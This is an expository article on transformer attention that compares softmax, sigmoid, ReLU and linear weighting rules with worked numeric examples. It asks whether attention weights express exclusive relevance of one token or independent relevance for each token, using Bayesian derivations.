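# Sigmoid, ReLU and linear attention: is relevance exclusive to one token or independent for each?

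## How attention weighs tokens, and what the weights might mean

Attention lets a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, combine information from different parts of a text. For each position in the text, it computes a weighted sum of vectors from the positions available to it. The weights usually come from a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. They therefore have the form of a probability distribution, and the weight on a word can be read as the probability that this word is the relevant one. Sigmoid attention instead gives each word its own number between 0 and 1, and these numbers can add up to five or to almost nothing. ReLU attention can produce weights above 1, and one form of linear attention produces negative weights as well. If models with such weights work about as well as softmax models, it becomes less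 clear whether a softmax weight is a probability, or what it would be the probability of.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with softmax attention, which is still the standard point of comparison. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 59 model releases and found designs diversifying, with a growing number of models that mix several kinds of attention layer. But most of the "sparse" methods in the survey, which restrict each position to a selected subset of tokens, still apply softmax to that subset.

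### From tokens to a weighted sum

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer using the surrounding text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, show why this is needed with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The next words could be "was too tired" or "was too wide", so "it" could refer to the chicken or the road. A useful vector for "it" should therefore draw on both "chicken" and "road", and both words have high weights in the attention pattern they show.

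To arrive at such a pattern, the model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices whose entries come from training. The products are the token's query, key and value. The query represents the token whose vector the model is currently revising, here "it". The key represents a token as a candidate for comparison with that query, and the value holds the content that the token will contribute. The model compares the query q with the key kⱼ of each available token by a dot product: it multiplies the matching components of the two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of components, gives the score:

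sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

Dividing the dot product by √d, where d is the number of components in each vector, keeps scores on a similar scale whatever the value of d. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. With the 64 components they used, a dot product would typically be about 8 in size, and the score about 1.

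A score can be any number, positive or negative. A weighting function then turns the scores into attention weights w₁ to wₙ, one for each of the n available tokens, and the output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

In a model that reads from left to right, the available tokens are the current one and those before it.

An attention head is one set of query, key and value matrices together with this computation. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each attention layer, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, uses 96 per layer. A layer joins the outputs of its heads and passes them through one more matrix. Since each head has its own weights, a layer can draw on several tokens even if each head concentrates on one. What the weights mean is therefore a separate question for each head.

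With any weighting function, a large weight on a token does not necessarily mean that the token has a large influence on the model's prediction. The weight determines how much a token contributes, and the value determines what it contributes, as Chedid (2026) points out in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*. If two tokens have identical values, moving weight from one to the other leaves the output unchanged.

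### Softmax, sigmoid, ReLU and linear weights

Take a head that is revising the vector for "it", and suppose for simplicity that only three tokens are available: "chicken", "road" and "because". Let their scores be 2, 2 and −2. (The scores are invented, and small enough to check by hand.)

Softmax raises the number e ≈ 2.718 to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

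Here exp(2) is about 7.389 and exp(−2) about 0.135, and the sum is 14.913. The weights come to 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009.

Sigmoid attention applies a function to each score on its own:

wⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sⱼ + b)))

The bias b is a constant that the head adds to every score. With b = 0, the weights are 0.881, 0.881 and 0.119. Their sum, the total mass, is 1.881, whereas under softmax it is always 1.

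Without the bias, a score of 0 gives a sigmoid weight of 0.5, so if scores lie around zero, the total weight grows in proportion to the number of tokens, as *Implementation of an Adaptive Transformer Accelerator for Accurate Outdoor Localization* (2026) notes. For 4,096 tokens it would be about 2,048. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends b = −log n, with the natural logarithm, which turns the weight into exp(sⱼ) / (exp(sⱼ) + n). A token with score 0 then gets 1/(n + 1), and n such tokens together get a little less than 1. In the example, this bias lowers the weights to 0.711, 0.711 and 0.043. Below, the bias is 0 unless stated otherwise.

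Some transformers also use sigmoid functions as gates that scale the output of an ordinary softmax head. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes this use from sigmoid attention, because such a gate does not change the attention weights.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero, so the three scores become 2, 2 and 0. Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, divide by the number of tokens as well:

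wⱼ = max(0, sⱼ) / n

That gives weights of 0.667, 0.667 and 0, which sum to 1.333. Their reason for dividing was again scale, since softmax weights average exactly 1/n and the division keeps ReLU weights at roughly that size when training starts. They state that such functions need not produce a probability distribution.

"Linear attention" covers two different rules. The simpler one leaves out the weighting function, so that the raw score is the weight:

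wⱼ = sⱼ

The weights are then 2, 2 and −2, and the head subtracts twice the value of "because" from its output. Linear attention is attractive because it saves computation. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that without softmax the weighted sum can be regrouped. The head adds up the products of values and keys once, in a single matrix, and multiplies that matrix by each new query, so it doesn't have to compare the query with every earlier token. The matrix works as a memory of fixed size.

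Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, get the same saving while keeping the weights positive. They pass the query and the keys through a function φ before the dot product, and divide by the sum:

wⱼ = φ(q) · φ(kⱼ) / (φ(q) · φ(k₁) + … + φ(q) · φ(kₙ))

Their φ turns each component x into x + 1 if x is positive and into exp(x) otherwise. These weights do add up to one, but the scores no longer determine them. Suppose queries and keys have a single component. A query of 1 with keys 2, 2 and −2 gives the example's scores of 2, 2 and −2, and so does a query of 2 with keys 1, 1 and −1. But the weights are 0.489, 0.489 and 0.022 in the first case and 0.458, 0.458 and 0.084 in the second.

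The table shows the rules that depend on the scores, for the running example and for a case where all three tokens match the query poorly.

| Weighting rule | Scores 2, 2, −2 | Total mass | Scores −4, −4, −4 | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 1 | 0.333 each | 1 |
| Sigmoid, b = 0 | 0.881, 0.881, 0.119 | 1.881 | 0.018 each | 0.054 |
| Sigmoid, b = −log n | 0.711, 0.711, 0.043 | 1.466 | 0.006 each | 0.018 |
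| ReLU, divided by n | 0.667, 0.667, 0 | 1.333 | 0 each | 0 |
| Linear, raw score | 2, 2, −2 | 2 | −4 each | −12 |

### What competition does to a weight

If a fourth token with a score of 4 joins the three, softmax gives it a weight of 0.785, and the other weights fall from 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009 to 0.106, 0.106 and 0.002. The match between "chicken" and the query is unchanged, but "chicken" loses most of its weight because the new token has a higher score. Under sigmoid attention, the new token gets a weight of 0.982 and the first three weights don't change. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), a paper on sigmoid attention in models of single-cell data, calls such weights "decoupled", meaning that each depends on only one query and one key, so several tokens can have a high weight at once.

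A longer context does lower the weights when the formula includes the number of tokens, n. Adding a fourth token lowers the weight of "chicken" from 0.711 to 0.649 in sigmoid attention with b = −log n, and from 0.667 to 0.5 in ReLU attention divided by n. The drop is the same whether the new token scores 4 or −40, so it adjusts only for length.

Competition comes from dividing by the sum. Dividing the three sigmoid weights by their total gives 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and each weight then depends on all the scores again.

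The other difference is that sigmoid weights depend on the general level of the scores, while softmax weights do not. Adding 2 to all three scores makes them 4, 4 and 0. The softmax weights stay the same, because the extra factor exp(2) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The sigmoid weights rise to 0.982, 0.982 and 0.5. If all three scores are −4, softmax gives each token a weight of one third, as it would if they were all 50, while sigmoid gives each 0.018. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) concludes that lowering every score together cannot reduce the total weight of a softmax head. A head with nothing useful to fetch must still place all its weight somewhere. This bears on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much weight although their content is of little use.

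If all three tokens have the same value vector v, softmax attention returns v whatever the scores are. Sigmoid attention returns 1.881v for scores of 2, 2 and −2, and 0.054v when all three scores are −4. The size of a sigmoid head's output can therefore reflect how well the context matched the query.

### Probability terms

Asking whether attention weights are probabilities requires three terms from Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as revising probabilities. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before considering some piece of evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after considering the evidence.

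Suppose "it" refers to either the chicken or the road, with a prior of 0.5 for each, and the sentence continues "was too tired". Say this continuation has a likelihood of 0.09 if "it" means the chicken and 0.01 if "it" means the road. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.045 and 0.005. Dividing both by their sum, 0.05, gives posteriors of 0.9 for the chicken and 0.1 for the road.

Softmax has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a positive number for each candidate divided by the sum over all candidates. Chedid warns that this resemblance does not by itself make attention weights posteriors. That requires further assumptions, such as a Gaussian distribution of queries around keys.

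A categorical variable takes exactly one value from a list, like the roll of a die, and the probabilities of its values add up to one. A Bernoulli variable has only two values, yes and no, and needs a single probability p. *Structured Attention Networks* (Kim, Denton and colleagues, 2017) applied this distinction to attention before the transformer was introduced. It described standard attention as a categorical variable over the positions of the input, and also described a sigmoid version with one yes-or-no variable per position. It noted that the sigmoid version allows several inputs, or none, to be selected for a query.

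In the running example, if the sigmoid weights are the probabilities of independent Bernoulli variables, the chance that "chicken" and "road" are both relevant is 0.881 × 0.881, or about 0.776. If the softmax weights describe a categorical variable, that chance is zero however close the two weights are, because only one token can be relevant.

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). For p = 0.881, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the logarithm of that is about 2, the score of "chicken". The sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability, so with b = 0 each score can be read as the log-odds that its token is relevant. A negative bias lowers those log-odds equally for every token. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so a single softmax score can't be read this way. "Chicken" scores 4 more than "because", so its softmax weight is exp(4),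 or about 55, times as large.

On both readings, the head computes an expected value without actually picking a token. This is the average result of drawing the relevant token or tokens at random, with the weights as probabilities, and adding up their values. Both readings give the same weighted sum, so we can't decide between them from the output formula.

### Four answers

What, then, is an attention weight the probability of? The literature offers four answers.

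- Exactly one token is relevant, and the weights are a posterior over which one it is. This is the exclusive reading, and it fits softmax. With three scores of −4, each token is still the source with probability one third, because some token has to be.
- At most one token is relevant. The tokens then compete with each other and also with a null option, "none of these". If the null option has a fixed score of 0, three scores of −4 leave each token with 0.017 and the null option with 0.948.
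- Any number of tokens may be relevant, each independently of the rest. This is the independent reading, and it fits sigmoid attention. Weights of 0.881 for both "chicken" and "road" are then no contradiction.
- The weights are not probabilities of anything. They are coefficients in a sum, and training sets them to whatever makes the output useful. A raw linear weight of −2 admits no other answer, and on this view the fact that softmax weights add up to one only keeps the output at a steady scale.

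## Softmax: exactly one token is the source

The strongest form of the exclusive reading is a statistical model in which each query has a hidden variable J, the position of the one token that supplies the information. The softmax weights are the posterior of J given the query, and the head's output is the expectation of the value vector. Chedid works out when this holds exactly, starting from a model in *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation* (Gabbur, Bilkhu and Movellan, 2021).

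In the running example, J is the position of "chicken", "road" or "because", with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. Chedid lets the source supply a random vector, called the payload, that only has to equal vⱼ on average when token j is the source. The head's output is then the expected payload, provided that knowing the values does not change the probabilities of the sources. It is also the single guess with the smallest expected squared distance from the payload. Any other guess increases that expected error by the squared distance between the guess and the head's output.

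### Deriving the weights from Bayes' rule

To get from this model to a softmax of dot products, we treat the query as evidence about J. Suppose that if token j is the source, the query is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in d dimensions) centred on that token's key. The variance σ² is the same for every component and every token. The likelihood of the query is then proportional to

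exp(−‖q − kⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖q − kⱼ‖ is the distance between query and key. Write πⱼ for the prior probability that token j is the source. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(J = j | q) = πⱼ exp(−‖q − kⱼ‖² / 2σ²) / Σᵢ πᵢ exp(−‖q − kᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The dot product appears when we expand the squared distance:

‖q − kⱼ‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖kⱼ‖² − 2 q · kⱼ

The term ‖q‖² is the same for every token, so it cancels. What remains is a softmax of

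(q · kⱼ) / σ² − ‖kⱼ‖² / 2σ² + log πⱼ

With σ² = √d, the first of these terms is the score. The posterior therefore equals the attention weight if the other two terms have the same sum for every token. This happens when all keys have the same length and all priors are equal, or, if the keys differ in length, when the prior is proportional to exp(‖kⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which cancels the key-length term.

We can check this by hand in one dimension, where √d = 1. With a query of 1 and keys of 2, 2 and −2, as before, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 9, so the likelihoods are proportional to 0.607, 0.607 and 0.011. Dividing by their sum gives 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, which are the softmax weights.

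If the key of "road" is 4 instead of 2, that key is as far from the query as the key of "because". With equal priors, the posterior is then 0.965 for "chicken" and 0.018 for each of the other two tokens. But the scores for "chicken", "road" and "because" are 2, 4 and −2, so softmax gives "road" 0.879 and "chicken" only 0.119. The two calculations agree only if "road" has a prior probability of 0.995.

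The effect is usually milder in more dimensions. With 64 independent components, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a key whose squared length is one standard deviation above average needs about twice the prior of an average key. As Chedid notes, this prior is legitimate because it is positive, sums to one and does not depend on the query. But it commits the exclusive reading to the claim that tokens with longer keys have a higher prior probability of being the source, whatever the query is. The derivation gives no reason to believe this except that it makes the formula come out right.

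This Gaussian model is also not the only one that could produce the weights. If we centre the query on c times the key, for any positive c, and set the variance to c√d, the dot-product term is still exactly the score, and the key-length term is c times as large. So even if the weights matched the posterior perfectly, we could not conclude that a token's key is the typical query for that token.

### Specifying a posterior and deriving one

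Gabbur and colleagues wanted a model for interactive image segmentation, where a person corrects a program's outline of an object by clicking. They imagined a bank of memory units, one per pixel. The model generates a query and a value by picking one unit at random and drawing both from that unit's Gaussians. The task is to find the most probable value given only the query.

The general method of Gabbur and colleagues starts from a guess at the value and improves it in rounds. Each round computes how probable each unit is given the query and the current guess, then uses these probabilities to update the guess. The attention weights therefore depend on values as well as keys. Ordinary attention is the special case in which all units have the same variances, the prior depends on vector lengths, and the Gaussians for the values are infinitely wide. A guess at the value then carries no information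 about the unit, so one round is enough. In this limit the most probable value is also the weighted average, so attention can be described either as finding the most probable value, as Gabbur and colleagues do, or as computing a mean, as Chedid does.

Following the Gaussian model, Gabbur and colleagues shifted the keys towards the queries observed in an image. Before any corrective clicks, this raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions by about 10 percentage points. The result supports using the model to design attention mechanisms. It doesn't show that softmax weights in an ordinary transformer are posterior probabilities, because the improvement came from changing the computation.

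We can also get the exclusive reading more quickly by defining P(J = j | q) as the softmax weight. Chedid distinguishes this direct specification from the derivation by Bayes' rule. The direct specification requires no prior, no Gaussian and no account of where queries come from, and the output is still an expected value. But it works with any positive weights that sum to one, including sigmoid weights divided by their total. The derivation also gives a reason why a particular score should count as evidence for a particular token, and that reason can be wrong.

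Attention weights can be useful without exactly matching the true posterior. Suppose the true posterior over two tokens is 0.6 and 0.4, and the attention weights are 0.5 each. If no value vector is longer than B, a bound in Chedid's paper limits the resulting output error to 0.2B.

Whether attention weights are a posterior also depends on which evidence we count. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) treats the attention distribution as a prior and keeps the word "posterior" for probabilities that also take the correct output into account. In "it was too tired", a head may reasonably give "chicken" and "road" equal weight before the word "tired" arrives. Those weights are a posterior with respect to the query but a prior with respect to "tired", which then moves the probabilities to 0.9 for "chicken" and 0.1 for "road". A head in a left-to-right model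 cannot use a word that comes later, so its weights are at best a posterior with respect to the query.

### Sources as connections

*Attention as Implicit Structural Inference* (Singh and Buckley, 2023) derives the softmax weights without assuming Gaussian queries. It treats tokens as nodes of a graph, where an edge means that one token depends on another, and the set of edges is the hidden variable. The model multiplies each graph's prior probability by the exponential of the total score of its edges. Attention is then an expectation over possible graphs.

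For a query with three available tokens, there are eight possible sets of edges: none, three single edges, three pairs, and all three. To recover standard attention, Singh and Buckley give each single edge a prior of one third and the other five sets a prior of zero. The posterior over these three edges is the softmax of the scores. For one query, choosing an edge is the same as choosing a token, because each edge connects the query to a different token, such as "it" to "chicken".

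In the graph version, exclusivity comes from the prior, which rules out every graph where "it" depends on both "chicken" and "road", whatever the scores are. Other priors are possible. Encoding the distance between tokens, for instance, amounts to giving some edges a higher prior than others. In slot attention, a method for separating the objects in an image, each piece of the input connects to exactly one of several queries, or "slots". The softmax then runs over the slots rather than the inputs, so the slots compete for each input. Kim and colleagues had earlier replaced the single choice with richer structures, such as segments of a sentence or branches of its grammatical tree.

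### A conditional mean, with no token to choose

As the context grows, softmax attention also approaches a quantity that doesn't involve choosing a token. Suppose we want to estimate the price of a 70-square-metre flat from recent sales. A sensible method is to average the prices of all the flats, with more weight on those close to 70 square metres. Each sale is an example of how price varies with size. The weights are positive and sum to one, but they don't express doubt about which flat is the true source of the price.

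*An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes attention this way. Keys correspond to sizes, values to prices, and the query to the size we are asking about. The hidden variable is a "concept" that all the tokens share, such as the meaning of a paragraph or the theme of an image. It determines how values relate to keys, and each token is one piece of evidence about it.

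They prove that, as the number of tokens grows, the output of softmax attention approaches a constant times the conditional mean

E[value | key = q]

This is the average value among tokens whose key equals the query. The "kernel" in "kernel conditional mean" is a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. In softmax attention, it is the exponential of the scaled dot product.

The result assumes that queries, keys and values all have length 1, and that the weighted examples give an increasingly accurate estimate of how values are distributed for each key. In ordinary kernel smoothing, the second condition requires the kernel to narrow as examples accumulate, so that eventually only very similar keys count. But the scaling by √d in attention stays fixed, and with a fixed kernel the limit is an average over keys near the query, which may differ from the average at the query itself.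 The analysis covers only models that see the whole input at once, not the left-to-right models behind most chatbots.

On this account, a weight of 0.01 measures how much one example counts in an estimate, not a 1% chance that the token is the source. If we double the length of the context by adding tokens of the same kind, the typical weight halves, even though no token has become less relevant.

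Zhang and colleagues go a step further. In their model, the formula that gives the exact posterior mean for a context of any length is a different one, in which the similarities among the keys matter too:

w = (S + λI)⁻¹ s

Here s lists the similarities between the query and each key, S holds the similarities among the keys, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that allows for noise. Suppose two keys have a similarity of 0.78 to each other, and their similarities to the query are 0.91 and 0.53. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.98 and −0.21. The output is a posterior mean, even though one weight is negative and the weights don't sum to one. A head can therefore do Bayesian inference with weights that aren't probabilities, as long as the hidden variable isn't a choice of token.

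### Being unsure of one token, or needing two

A head might give "chicken" and "duck" a weight of one half each in both "The chicken met the duck, and it" and "The chicken met the duck, and they". The exclusive reading fits "it", which refers to one of the two birds, though we can't tell which. For "they", the same weights still mean that exactly one bird is the source, with even odds, even though any reader would take the word to refer to both.

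The output is ½v(chicken) + ½v(duck) in either case, provided the value vectors are the same. Later layers can treat the sentences differently only if the information reaches them another way, for instance through the vectors for "it" and "they". So when a head spreads its weight over several tokens, we can't tell from the attention weights alone whether it is averaging over rival candidates or collecting material from all of them.

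In the standard version of Deng and colleagues' model, the hidden variable picks a single token. In a second version, the variable is a mixture of tokens, such as "half chicken, half duck", and the model has a probability distribution over mixtures. This version can represent the difference between "they" and "it", because the distribution can concentrate on the even mixture for "they" and divide between "all chicken" and "all duck" for "it". Both distributions average to half chicken and half duck, and ordinary attention passes on only that average.

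If exactly one token is the source, the correct method is to predict from each token separately and then average the predictions, using the posterior as weights. Averaging the values first can give a different result. Chedid gives an example with two equally probable values, −1 and 1, and a later step that squares its input. Squaring each value and then averaging gives 1, while averaging first and then squaring gives 0. The two orders agree when all the weight is on one token, or when everything after the head is linear. Deng and colleagues prove that the gap is otherwise limited by how sharply the prediction curves as the mixture changes.

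They also tested which order works better in machine translation and in answering questions about images. Models that made a prediction from each source token and then averaged the predictions did better than standard attention. The exact calculation is slow because it repeats the prediction for each token. An approximation kept most of the gain and ran almost as fast as standard attention. A cruder method, which trains on one randomly sampled token at a time, lost the gain.

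The models improved when they treated exactly one token as the source, which suggests that the exclusive reading describes those tasks well. This is plausible in translation, where a word in one language often corresponds to a word in the other. But the improvement was over standard attention, so standard attention was not already doing what the single-source model requires. The exact calculation would take far more computation in a transformer, because every layer has many heads and many layers follow each head. With 96 heads, it would have to cover every combination of one source per head.

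### Can several heads and layers supply several tokens?

A model often needs information from several tokens at once, most plainly to interpret "they". To predict what comes after a verb, it may need the verb's subject, its object and a "not" from earlier in the sentence. If the exclusive reading means that exactly one token can be relevant, it seems false for ordinary text.

A defender of the one-source assumption can answer that J belongs to a single head, and a transformer has many heads and layers. One head can have the subject as its source and another the object, and the layer concatenates their outputs instead of averaging them. Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 3. A single head with equal weights returns 2, as it would for values of 0 and 4. Two heads that each put all their weight on a different token return 1 and 3, so later layers have both values.

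This works when the heads specialise. If both heads give each token a weight of one half, both return 2 and the second head adds nothing. If we also read those weights as probabilities and treat the two sources as independent, the heads have the same source half of the time. So the exclusive reading of each head does not by itself explain how a layer collects two particular tokens. The heads have to be coordinated, and the model of a single head does not include any coordination. Chedid makes a related point about the joined output. Each head's result is a posterior mean given that head's own query, keys and values. To read the results together as one posterior mean, we need a joint model of the sources and shared evidence, neither of which joining the outputs provides.

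This answer also changes the claim from "exactly one token is relevant" to "exactly one token is the source for this head", so a layer with 96 heads could have up to 96 relevant tokens. The exclusive reading remains tenable for each head, but it no longer describes how many words matter to a sentence. If a head regularly divides its weight between two tokens and the model needs both, the exclusive reading would still wrongly describe the division as uncertainty about which token is the source.

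The existence of multiple heads also doesn't show that each one selects a token, because Zhang and colleagues give a reason for having them that needs no hidden token. If a single head's keys have as many components as the token vectors, each key normally determines its token vector, and therefore its value. In a very long context, the conditional mean then reduces to a fixed linear function of the query, and the rest of the context makes no difference. With several heads, the keys are shorter, so many different token vectors share a key, and the conditional mean averages their values.

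A head in the second layer could also receive the content of several words from a single source, because after the first layer the vector at one position can already contain information from others. Chedid allows for this and adds that one source variable need not capture all the relationships that matter for a prediction. In later layers, J therefore names a position, whose content may come from words elsewhere.

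In a small experiment, Singh and Buckley generated a chain of three vectors, x₀, x₁ and x₂, each a noisy transformation of the one before, and hid them in random order among vectors of pure noise. The model had to start from x₂ and predict a number that depended on the sum of x₁ and x₀. One layer of softmax attention failed, and its weights favoured a single position. Two layers did well. The structure of the task suggests that they could do this with one source each, if the first layer brings x₀ into the vector at x₁ and the second carries the result to x₂.

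Singh and Buckley also built a single layer that nearly matched the two-layer model with no more parameters than an ordinary layer. It adds the weights for two steps along the graph to the weights for one step, so x₂ draws on x₁ and also on whatever x₁ draws on. The weight was balanced across the two positions. Each set of weights sums to one, so together they add up to 2. A single layer could therefore handle the task once its weights no longer had to represent a single choice.

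The experiment fits the defender's answer about layers, at least for a chain in which each token leads to the next. It is much weaker evidence about heads, because it compared one layer with two, and Singh and Buckley limit their theory to a single head. For "they", neither "chicken" nor "duck" leads to the other, so separate heads would be a more natural way to attend to both than extra layers, but this task does not test that.

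## Sigmoid: each token is relevant or not, independently

To interpret "they" in "The chicken met the duck, and they", a model needs both birds, and the independent reading allows a single head to supply them. Every token j has its own hidden variable zⱼ, which is 1 if the token is relevant to the query and 0 if it isn't. Kim and colleagues set this model and the standard one beside a third, in which neighbouring tokens influence each other. With yes-or-no variables, the output is the expected sum of the relevant tokens' values:

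E[z₁v₁ + … + zₙvₙ] = P(z₁ = 1) v₁ + … + P(zₙ = 1) vₙ

If the probabilities are the sigmoid weights, this is exactly what a sigmoid head computes.

In "The chicken met the duck, and they", a sigmoid head can give each bird a weight of 0.9, so its output is close to the sum of the two value vectors. If the sentence continues with "it" instead, the head can give each bird 0.5. The weights sum to 1.8 in the first case and 1 in the second, so later layers can tell the two sentences apart, which they couldn't do if softmax gave each bird 0.5 in both. But the independent reading still describes "it" badly. If each bird is independently relevant with probability 0.5, there is a 0.25 chance that both are relevant and a 0.25 chance that neither is, whereas a reader is sure that exactly one is.

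The formula for the expected sum holds whether or not the variables are independent, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. Independence is a further assumption about how probable each combination is, and the third model of Kim and colleagues drops it. Suppose a Japanese word consists of two characters with scores of 2 and 0. With independent variables, their weights are 0.881 and 0.5. A chain model can add a bonus, say 2, to any selection that contains both neighbours. The four possible selections (neither, the first, the second, both) then have total scores of 0, 2, 0 and 4. If we take the exponentials of these scores and divide each by their sum, we get the probability of each selection. The first character is then relevant with probability 0.969 and the second with probability 0.869. The second character's probability rises more because its neighbour is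 probably relevant.

A text of 50 characters has about 10¹⁵ possible selections. For a chain, the forward-backward algorithm finds each character's probability of being selected without listing every selection, and its running time is proportional to the length of the text.

### A separate test for each token

In the exclusive model, the query was drawn from a Gaussian centred on the key of the one relevant token, so the tokens' probabilities of being relevant summed to one. To derive a sigmoid of a dot product, we instead take each token separately and compare two hypotheses about the query. If token j is relevant, the query is drawn from a Gaussian centred on kⱼ; otherwise, it is drawn from one centred on zero. Both Gaussians have variance σ² in every component.

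For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds: the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Jordan and Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, write the posterior of any two-class problem this way, as the sigmoid of the log likelihood ratio plus the log prior odds. So far this is only algebra. The assumptions matter for whether the likelihood ratio is simple. If ρ is the prior probability that the token is relevant, the Gaussians give

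log-odds = (‖q‖² − ‖q − kⱼ‖²) / 2σ² + log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

and expanding the squared distance turns this into

log-odds = (q · kⱼ) / σ² − ‖kⱼ‖² / 2σ² + log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

When σ² = √d, the first term is the score, so the log-odds that a token is relevant are its score, minus a term for the length of its key, plus the log prior odds. If the last two terms together equal the bias b, the sigmoid of the log-odds is the attention weight.

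Jordan and Bishop note that the log-odds are a linear function of the input for a family of distributions that includes the Poisson and the gamma as well as the Gaussian, as long as the two classes share the same scale and differ only in location.

The terms for key length and prior also appeared in Chedid's derivation of the softmax, but there they cancelled if they were the same for every token. A sigmoid weight depends on the general level of the scores, so here the values of these terms have to be right even if every token shares them. In the one-dimensional example, the query is 1 and the key for "chicken" is 2, so the query is at a distance of 1 from both the key and zero. The query is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it is no evidence about whether "chicken" is relevant. With even prior odds, the posterior is 0.5. To get the sigmoid weight of 0.881 from this model, we have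 to assume prior odds of 7.4 to 1 that the token is relevant.

We can remove the key-length term by choosing the centres differently. If the query is centred on ½kⱼ when the token is relevant and on −½kⱼ when it isn't, the log likelihood ratio is exactly (q · kⱼ)/σ². In the example, the centres are 1 and −1, the query lies exactly on the first, and the log-odds are 2 with even prior odds. But this is a strange model of irrelevance, because an irrelevant token makes queries pointing away from its key more likely. With a background centred on zero, an irrelevant token has no bearing on the query, which is closer to the usual meaning of "irrelevant". So the same weight of 0.881 can result from a strong prior and no evidence, or from an even prior and fairly strong evidence, and the head's computation gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

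### The bias as prior odds

If the key-length term is absent, the bias is the log prior odds. Ramapuram and colleagues recommend b = −log n, which then gives every token prior odds of 1 to n, or a prior probability of 1/(n + 1). The expected number of relevant tokens among n is therefore n/(n + 1), a little less than one. In the running example, each of the three tokens has a prior probability of 0.25, and including the scores raises the expected number of relevant tokens from 0.75 to 1.466.

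Expecting about one relevant token is a much weaker assumption than being certain of exactly one. In a long text, these prior odds give a probability of about 0.37 that no token is relevant, 0.37 that exactly one is, and 0.26 that two or more are. Under the exclusive reading, the prior probability of exactly one relevant token is 1.

The choice also implies that doubling the text's length roughly halves each token's prior probability of being relevant, so the expected number of relevant tokens stays at about one. That seems right for finding the noun that "it" refers to, since a longer text doesn't usually supply more such nouns, but wrong for a head that collects every mention of a name, where the number of relevant tokens should grow with the text and a fixed bias would be the better prior. Models that process text from left to right have a further problem. If n is the length of the whole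 text, say 4,096, and the bias is the same everywhere, the tenth position has only ten available tokens and a prior expectation of about 0.002 relevant ones.

Ramapuram and colleagues chose the bias to control the scale of the output, not as a prior, and their experiments treat b as a setting to tune. Interpreting the bias as prior odds also depends on the key-length term. With 64 independent components of variance 1, a typical key has a squared length of 64, which lowers the log-odds by 4 in the model with a background centred on zero. For n = 4,096, the bias is −8.3. If 4 of that accounts for key length, the log prior odds are −4.3, which means odds of 1 to 75, and we should expect about 54 relevant tokens rather than one.

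Researchers did choose a sigmoid bias as a prior for models that match images with captions. These models used to learn with a softmax loss, in which the captions in a batch compete for each image. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, which instead classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not. In a batch of 1,000 images with their captions, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs match. Without a correction, the non-matching pairs would dominate the first steps of training. SigLIP therefore adds a learnable bias that starts at −10, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 22,000, so that training begins close to the true proportion of matches.

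SigLIP makes the same change as sigmoid attention, from competition to separate judgements, but its probabilities are trained against labels. Each pair is labelled as matching or not, and the loss penalizes the model for giving a high probability to a pair that doesn't match. Language model training has no labels for whether a token is relevant to a query. The training signal reaches an attention weight only through the weight's effect on the prediction, so nothing directly trains a weight of 0.9 to mean that such tokens are relevant nine times out of ten.

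### One query, several explanations

In the derivation, we tested each token against the query separately. But there is only one query, and the independent reading allows several tokens to be relevant to it. If "chicken" and "road" are both relevant, the query would have to be drawn both from a Gaussian centred on the key of "chicken" and from one centred on the key of "road". We need a model of how the query is distributed when both are relevant, and in most such models the posteriors are no longer independent.

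Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, illustrate the problem with a house that jumps. There are two independent possible causes, an earthquake and a truck hitting the house. Each has a bias of −10, so its prior odds are about 1 to 22,000, and either one alone gives the house an even chance of jumping. Once the house has jumped, each cause has a posterior probability of about 0.5. The probability that both occurred is only about 1 in 22,000, rather than the 0.25 it would be if they were still independent, because either cause is enough to explain the jump and the two rarely occur together. Observing the jump therefore makes the independent causes almost mutually exclusive. Learning that there was an earthquake removes the reason to suspect a truck, an effect that statisticians call explaining away.

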